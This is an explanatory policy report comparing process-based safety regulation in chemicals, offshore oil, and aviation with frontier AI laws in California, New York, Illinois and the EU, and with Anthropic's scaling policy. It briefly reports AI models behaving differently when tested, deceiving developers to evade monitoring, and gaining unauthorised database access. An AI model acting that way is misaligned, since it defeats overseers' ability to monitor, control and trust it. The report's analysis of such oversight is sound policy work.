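The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act comes closer to a test of planning by itself. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s, environmental campaigners seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of toxic chemicals. To avoid that, industry negotiated with them and accepted a planning law, which the legislature passed unanimously in 1989.

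The Act applies to companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals. They must trace how the chemicals move through their plants, plan how to use less of them, and report to the state on their planning. A state-authorised planner must certify that each plan meets the legal criteria. The company doesn't have to carry out the plan, and because the plan stays confidential, local residents can't press the company to do so. The law relies on managers discovering changes they will want to make anyway, for example because toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of.

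Massachusetts reported that its companies used 41% less of these chemicals in 1999 than in 1990 and that toxic emissions fell by 87%, and it credited the law with at least part of these reductions. But several other New England states without a comparable law also reduced emissions faster than the national average.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, dealt with this problem by comparing states. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared the change in releases at those subject to a planning law with the change at the rest. A national trend, such as cleaner technology, would affect both groups and so could not explain a difference between them.

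Plants subject to a planning law made an extra reduction of about 30% in their releases compared with other plants. They were also more likely to change their products or processes to create less waste, which is the kind of change they had to look for under these laws. The effect lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law, possibly because plants made the cheap changes first and then ran out of them.

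This is probably the best evidence that requiring companies to plan can change what they do, even when the law doesn't make them follow the plan. But states that passed planning laws may have been putting more pressure on polluters in other ways. The result is also an average over fourteen laws, so it can't show which version worked best.

The data are a larger concern. They come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which companies report their own emissions. A plant doesn't have to report a chemical if it handles less than a threshold amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases fall to zero even though its actual releases barely change. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that such gaps could account for up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. Planning laws may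 make the problem worse by encouraging plants to use less, which pushes more of them below the threshold. The register also measures releases by weight, so a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen.

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, avoided part of this problem by using only chemicals whose reporting threshold did not change. She studied 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that average releases fell by 11.5–12.4% after a state adopted a pollution prevention programme. The reduction was 24% among early adopters and 5% among late adopters. These programmes included free technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so her estimate doesn't isolate the effect of planning duties. Advice and education reduced releases the most.

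Bui's results on enforcement are more relevant to process duties in general. Penalties for failing to report made little difference, except for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, which she suggests may reflect a change in reporting rather than in pollution. A regulator that can't verify companies' figures may therefore be unable to tell whether a law has changed their conduct or only their reports.

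Research on companies that voluntarily adopt environmental management systems is also a reason for caution. Coglianese and Nash conclude that most of the evidence links these systems to lower pollution. But companies that volunteer may already have been more committed, and some studies found no benefit. British sites with these systems kept better records and trained their workers better than similar sites without them, but had no fewer accidents.

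### Chemical plants after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Over a dozen accidents at American chemical plants during the 1980s could have been similarly disastrous. Congress concluded that poor management was an important cause, and in 1990 it ordered two sets of planning requirements. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule to protect workers, and in 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency issued one to protect the surrounding public.

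The workers' rule is called process safety management, where "process" means any use, storage or handling of a listed chemical. A company must analyse what could go wrong in each process and rank the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect and whether there have been incidents before. It must then identify controls and write operating procedures for normal conditions and emergencies. It certifies the procedures every year and audits its own compliance every three years. The rule covers more than 25,000 sites, and the public safety rule covers more than 15,000.

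The evidence on outcomes is limited. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that safety practices improved, and that both industry and unions supported the rules. They also cite a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period came before the first rule took effect, and there was no comparison group.

Later accidents exposed two weaknesses. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, although the refinery was subject to the workers' rule. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent investigator, reported in 2007 that managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. That rate mostly reflects slips, falls and similar accidents, and is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The Board also criticised the regulator for carrying out very few of the thorough inspections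 needed to enforce the rule.

The other weakness was that the rules covered only listed chemicals. In 2013 a fire at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. The company had filed an accident plan with the Environmental Protection Agency for its ammonia tanks, as the law required. Neither federal rule listed ammonium nitrate, so neither required a plan for an ammonium nitrate explosion. A process duty that applies only to listed dangers shares a weakness with fixed rules, because it doesn't cover dangers that regulators leave off the list.

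### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed one of its safety valves for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire spread to pipelines carrying gas from neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the system of work permits, which should have told the night shift about the missing valve, had broken down. He also found the government's inspections superficial. An inspector had visited the platform shortly before the disaster without discovering how badly the permit system was working. Cullen recommended moving offshore safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive and replacing many detailed rules with safety cases.

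Regulations passed in 1992 require the operator of each platform to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident. The operator must show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and that its management system will keep them under control. It must also plan for the failure of those measures, including how people will shelter and escape. The operator chooses the methods, but it can't run the platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. This process duty is much stronger than the one in Massachusetts, because somebody outside the company judges the plan and can stop work.

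No accident on a British platform since then has killed nearly as many people, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. If a disaster on this scale would have happened once every thirty years on average without the reform, there would still be about a 37% chance of a thirty-year period with none. The National Academies say that a regulation's effect on catastrophic risk is generally difficult to establish in high-hazard industries.

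Smaller events are more informative because there are enough of them to count. Serious oil and gas leaks on British platforms have become much less common since the 1990s, but safety cases can't explain all of the decline. Production has also fallen, and equipment has improved. Soon after the Piper Alpha disaster, the government also introduced a fixed rule requiring emergency valves that can isolate a platform from its pipelines, which directly addressed the way the fire had spread.

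Comparing countries doesn't settle whether process-based regulation works either. The United States relied mainly on detailed offshore rules until the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in 2010, and then also required operators to maintain a safety management system. But Australia had adopted safety cases well before its own large blowout at the Montara oil field in 2009.

### The Nimrod safety case

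On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached an exposed section of a very hot air duct. The duct and the fuel system had been close together for decades.

BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared its safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, wrote in his 2009 report that the safety case had been the best opportunity to discover the design flaws before they killed anyone, and called the work a "lamentable job from start to finish".

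The hazard analysis failed first. The people doing it should have recognised that fuel could reach the hot duct, but they misjudged the danger. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Staff who made this assumption used the safety case to document a conclusion they had already reached.

The next failure was in following up. When BAE Systems presented its work as complete in 2004, it had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and it didn't make the extent of this clear to the Ministry. The project team later dealt with the remaining hazards on what Haddon-Cave considered an inadequate and unrealistic basis. The team also didn't revisit the analysis, as it should have, when a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod later in 2004.

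External review also failed, because QinetiQ approved work that its representative had not read. On paper, the Nimrod had a hazard analysis, a process for closing hazards and an independent check, but none of them worked as an honest search for danger.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the belief that the aircraft was safe. His findings are good evidence of how a process can fail, but not of how often it does, because inquiries investigate crashes that happened, not those prevented because a safety case led engineers to move a duct.

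### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On each flight, false readings from one sensor repeatedly triggered the software, and the pilots could not keep control.

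Aircraft certification in the United States mixes fixed rules with process duties. A manufacturer must analyse how each system could fail, classify how serious each failure would be, and show that the most serious ones are extremely unlikely. The Federal Aviation Administration authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency doesn't have enough specialists to do all the checking itself.

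Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS, but wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, and judged the result catastrophic. The House of Representatives' transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result.

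Boeing also failed to revise its assessment properly when it extended MCAS to low speeds and let each activation move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A panel of American and foreign aviation regulators reported in 2019 that Boeing had not fully updated the certification documents. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and its staff knew too little about the software to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about the change to MCAS. The group therefore left MCAS out of its report on pilot training.

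Delegation made these errors harder to catch. The authorised employees owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

The FAA itself was responsible for the last failure, which came after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened less than five months after the first. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It also restricted delegation for new critical features until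 the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

Regulators also used delegated certification to approve many other airliners during decades in which flying became extremely safe, so this case doesn't show that it never works. But that safety also depended on strict design rules and on lessons from thousands of earlier accidents and near misses. MCAS was a new feature whose dangers had not shown up in those incidents, so the process relied more heavily on Boeing's analysis and candour.

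### What carries over to AI

Process duties have the best record where companies see the same kinds of failure repeatedly. A juice plant measures the temperature of every batch, so its staff know within minutes if heating has failed. Some AI failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or an agent deleting the wrong files, also happen often enough for a developer to find patterns and test whether a change has helped. Coglianese and Crum suggest a compulsory central system for reporting AI incidents, so that companies and regulators can connect similar cases. They cite the FAA's anonymous reporting system for dangerous behaviour by pilots and a voluntary repository of AI incidents as signs that this is feasible.

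Small failures are a less useful guide to catastrophes with different causes. BP's injury rate at Texas City was accurate, but it didn't measure the risk of an explosion. Similarly, a developer could reduce the number of harmful answers its chatbot gives each month without learning much about whether thieves could steal the model or whether it would help an expert build a weapon. A regulator would repeat BP's mistake if it used the number of harmful answers to judge those risks.

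HACCP also depends on settled science. Microbiologists know which bacteria make people ill and how much heat kills them, so a plant can set a critical limit with confidence. An AI developer can't calculate which combination of safeguards would make misuse 100,000 times less likely, and people intent on misuse will look for ways around whatever it installs. Trained staff misjudged even the Nimrod's simpler hazard, although engineers had long known to keep fuel away from hot metal.

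AI has one clear advantage for inspection, which is that there are few frontier developers. American regulators have to supervise tens of thousands of chemical sites, and meat inspectors had a backlog of unread plans going back years. In AI, a small expert team could read every risk assessment closely and question the people who wrote it. Such a team would be hard to assemble. Meat inspectors who were in the plants every day could not judge a hazard analysis, because they had been trained to examine carcasses. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still failed to keep track of one piece of software. An AI regulator would start with much less expertise and would compete with developers for the same staff.

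Measurement is the hardest part to transfer to AI. A meat sample either contains *Salmonella* or it doesn't, and the bacteria don't behave differently when tested, as AI models sometimes do. Bennear's study also can't be repeated for AI. She could detect an effect because she had data on 31,000 plants, some in states with planning laws and some in states without. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they release models worldwide and change their practices at about the same time, so even a 30% reduction in risk probably wouldn't show up in the statistics.

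Legislators will therefore have to judge AI process duties by evidence closer to the work itself. The inquiries suggest checking whether a developer's assessment identifies dangers its managers had not already accepted, whether open problems get resolved, whether the developer revises the analysis when the model changes, and whether a serious warning ever delays a release.

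## What do current AI laws require of developers?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, but as of December 2026 only California and the EU are enforcing theirs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will phase its law in between January 2027 and January 2028. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has been applying it in stages since February 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in such laws on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

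The United States has no equivalent federal law. A December 2025 executive order allowed the government to withhold funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led several states to narrow or abandon legislation but did not stop California, New York or Illinois. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill that would turn the three states' approach into federal law. Congress had not acted by late November, when Rubenstein's *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) urged the states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted.

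### California's cycle, from framework to revision

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the Act, concentrates on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so ten thousand small frauds would not count. It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision;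 or evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer preparing to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon must already have published a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The list of topics is a fixed rule, and a reader could check compliance with it in an hour, but the developer chooses the content. The Act would allow one company to set its threshold at a model that helps biology graduates and another to set it at a model that helps people with no training.

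Unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the Act codifies what major companies already claimed to do. The duty to comply still matters, because the state can now penalise a company for breaking its own commitments.

The effect of this duty depends on how the developer words its framework. If the framework promises that two outside teams will test every new model for biological risks, using only one team breaks the law. The promise works like a fixed rule the company wrote for itself. If the framework says only that the company will "consider" outside testing, the state would struggle to prove a breach. SB 53 therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones.

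The Act's requirement to test a model before release comes from several provisions together, none of which states it directly. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and the company must follow that process. By the time of release, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the Act sets no minimum for their involvement. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions.

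SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a model's release. If a developer found that its model substantially increased the risk of a biological attack, the law would not itself prevent the release, as long as the developer's framework allowed it and its report was truthful. The binding sections contain no general duty to keep risk at a reasonable level, although "due care" appears in the legislature's opening findings. Brookings therefore goes further than the text when it argues that the catastrophic risk standard creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate.

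The Act also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's open records law.

After release, every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These deadlines are fixed rules, but they start only when one of four things has happened:

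- Someone has gained access to, altered or stolen a model's weights, and this has led to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm.
- A developer has lost control of a model, and this has caused death or injury.
- A model has deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

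Only the last of these lets the state learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. If thieves copied a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it had led to an injury. This is a serious gap because a process duty depends on early warnings.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53 requires companies to describe in a framework how they identify and respond to incidents, but a company could do this without promising to preserve the records an investigator would need.

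Finally, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change may weaken the framework. The law does not clearly require the developer to publish a change before releasing a model that depends on it, so the public might learn of a lower standard only after the developer has applied it.

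California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially misleading statement about its risks. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the Act's civil penalty does not apply to them.

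Employees are another source of information for the state. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to whoever raised a concern, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. These precise procedural rules could help reveal when a developer is not following its written framework.

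### Why California chose to "trust but verify"

SB 53 replaced a more prescriptive bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to build a way to shut down their models and cloud computing companies to verify their customers' identities. Critics objected to these requirements and to the bill's new liability for harm caused by AI. An expert group then produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its recommendations on an ethos of "trust but verify".

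The fullest defence of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts before it has good evidence may lock in policies that don't work, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, *Trust but Verify* argues that the state should trust them to design their own risk management but make them disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies would then check what the companies say, and the resulting evidence should help legislators write better laws later.

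On this argument, SB 53 is partly a way to find out what to regulate. A legislature that doesn't yet know which safeguards work can still require companies to reveal what they are doing, which answers one objection to the Act's light demands. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that mandated transparency is the right place to start when prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. The institute generally favours free markets, so its support suggests that the approach appeals to people who would oppose heavier regulation.

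The strategy's success depends on the quality of the evidence. The legislature found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. If two developers each report that their model is below their own biological threshold, the results may mean quite different things. Developers also write the published summaries themselves and may redact material to protect trade secrets or security.

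The incident-reporting rules limit the evidence further. Singer and colleagues write that, since SB 53 passed, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. But under the Act's definitions, a developer probably wouldn't have to report such a break-in unless it caused catastrophic harm, caused death or injury through loss of control, or involved the model deceiving its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The state could therefore miss some of the most important evidence the Act was meant to generate.

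California has done more to establish trust than to set up verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the Act does not require it to test models or check whether a company follows its own framework. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expect early choices, including how much detail frameworks must contain, to shape how the state manages risk for years. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the outcome.

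### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than California's law. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This principle would have given the state a basis for challenging the release itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, removed the prohibition. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes how the amendment brought New York's law closely into line with California's.

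The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the definitions in California's SB 53 and its ten topics for a framework. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's wording may give the state a slightly better basis for rejecting a vague framework, although neither state defines how much detail is enough.

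The states differ more on incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. The period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. However, both states cover the same four types of incident, so New York will receive faster reports about the same narrow set of events.

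New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by the large developers. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement identifying their owners and contacts. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for reporting on internal use, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. The office can also make rules and may consider new reporting requirements, so New York could require more detail without passing another law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended Act has no whistleblower provisions like California's.

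Illinois's law closely mirrors those of California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law takes the 72-hour deadline and the higher penalties from New York, and protects whistleblowers as California does. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

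The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the Act requires developers to follow their frameworks, the audit should reveal any failure to do so, but it won't necessarily reveal that a framework is too weak, since the auditor checks compliance with the Act and doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

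Illinois will require developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, but will not require them to have a framework or commission an audit until January 2028.

### The EU's prohibitions and its process for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act contains much clearer examples of both forms. Article 5 lists prohibited practices. For example, a company may not build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras, or use AI to infer its employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Assessing the risk and adding safeguards doesn't exempt a company from these bans. They have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

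Some of the prohibitions are less precise than others. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A developer can tell from the text whether the ban on scraping facial images applies to it, but may have to wait for a regulator or court to decide how much harm is "significant".

For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on a duty to follow a process. These systems include software used to select job applicants, decide who gets a loan or mark exams. Article 9 requires the company that supplies such a system to manage its risks through a "continuous iterative process" for as long as the system is in use. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to take the following steps.

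1. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The software might, for instance, give lower scores to women who have taken a career break.
2. It estimates how serious each risk is, both when employers use the software as intended and when they misuse it in predictable ways, such as rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading the applications.
3. It adds what it learns from monitoring the software after sale.
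4. It removes or reduces the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, adds controls for those that remain, and gives employers the information and training they need.
5. It tests the software against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company then repeats the analysis as new evidence arrives. Article 9 specifies these steps in far more detail than SB 53 does, but doesn't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

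The Act sets fixed rules alongside this process. Suppliers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the police use AI to identify someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, at least two qualified people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators could set these requirements because they didn't need to know how a particular system might fail.

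Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, Article 9 would apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Under the proposal, Article 9 would apply to such uses by December 2027 at the latest, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices by August 2028. If those dates were adopted, suppliers of high-risk systems would not yet have to comply in December 2026.

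### Europe's duties for the most capable models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, a threshold one-tenth of that in the American state laws. Developers have had to meet these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those that don't since August 2026.

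Article 55 states developers' main duties. They must evaluate their models using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. Unlike SB 53, the article directly requires developers to reduce the risk. But words such as "adequate" are typical of a principle, and a developer could not learn from Article 55 alone how many tests to run or when it had done enough.

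The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this in another adequate way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

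The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, which form a cycle like California's but with much more specific steps. The developer writes a framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, the developer must examine the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, and look for any others. For biological risk, for example, it would gather existing research, test the model, work out how someone might use it to cause harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

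The developer then compares the result with criteria that it set in advance. These normally include capability tiers, which serve as thresholds, and must leave a safety margin for error. The developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or hold it back. A developer that found a substantial risk of a biological attack therefore could not simply publish the finding and release the model, which SB 53 might allow. But the developer writes the criteria and makes the first judgement about whether the model meets them, so how strict the condition is depends on the developer, unless the AI Office challenges it.

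The Code also requires a report on each model, which the developer normally sends to the AI Office by the time of release. The report has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, so it resembles a safety case. The developer must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. The developer must also assess its framework at least once a year.

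Deadlines for reporting incidents vary with the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for certain other serious harms. Theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody has been injured, so a developer would have to report such a theft to the AI Office but could lawfully leave it out of its reports to California.

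The public may learn less in Europe than in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments. Under the Code, developers give the AI Office much fuller documents, but they have to publish summaries only if these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU therefore relies more on its officials to notice a weak framework, and less on journalists, researchers and competitors, than California does.

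### How much each law leaves to the developer

California leaves developers nearly all the important decisions about safety. They choose the thresholds, tests, safeguards and level of risk they will accept, and can change any of these by revising their frameworks. New York and Illinois leave developers the same decisions, but New York's office can demand more information and refuse a slower reporting schedule. Illinois's auditors will make it harder for companies to depart from their frameworks unnoticed, though a company with an undemanding framework could still pass an audit.

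The EU gives developers less discretion, though how much varies within the Act. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, and developers have no discretion over those it clearly describes. Article 9 lets providers of high-risk systems choose their safeguards but prescribes how they identify risks and the order of steps for addressing them. For the most capable models, the Code specifies four risks, requires outside evaluation in most cases, and allows release only if the risk is found acceptable. A developer that rejects the Code has some more freedom in how it complies but must still meet the duties in Article 55.

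For catastrophic risks, none of these laws sets a numerical limit or names a capability level at which every developer must stop. Their fixed rules mostly specify who is covered, what documents must contain and when they are due.

The EU column below covers only the most capable general-purpose models and combines Article 55 with the steps in the Code.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
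|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for disclosure statements; January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Risk assessment | As the developer's framework provides, with a summary published by release | As in California | As in California, with summaries in machine-readable form | Required; the Code sets the steps and four risks to examine |
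| Published framework | Yes, on ten topics | Yes, on the same topics "in detail" | Yes, on the same topics | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only where needed |
| Adherence to the framework | Required by law | Required by law | Required by law and audited | Commitment under the Code |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
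| External review | No minimum; the developer discloses how far outsiders took part | No minimum; same disclosure | Annual independent audit of compliance | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| Revision | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | As in California | As in California | Yearly framework assessment; model reports at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
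| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

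## Why did Anthropic replace fixed commitments with recurring risk reports?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried both rule-based and process-based governance on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out which safeguards a model would need at each level of ability, and implied that the company would stop if they weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that implied promise and committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. This is about as close as AI governance comes to a direct comparison of fixed rules and process duties, although in the meantime Anthropic's models also became far more capable and the prospects for strict regulation got worse.

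Anthropic's policy was the first safety framework of its kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Many other companies modelled theirs on it, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on these frameworks. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework, so the duty in California's SB 53 to follow a published framework presumably applies to that document.

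### Thresholds, safeguards and an implied pause

The original policy paired capability thresholds with required safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For biological weapons, this roughly meant that Anthropic regularly tested whether its models could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such a weapon. If Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters that are hard to trick and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause development and release until they were.

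Anthropic's policy always allowed exceptions to its commitments. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment was conditional in principle, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers thought the commitment to pause was binding.

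Even the routine requirements proved hard to follow exactly. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending it. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Missing the deadline probably did no harm, since staff used the extra days to improve the tests. Leaving out the techniques was potentially more serious because it can make a model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic judged that risk to be low.

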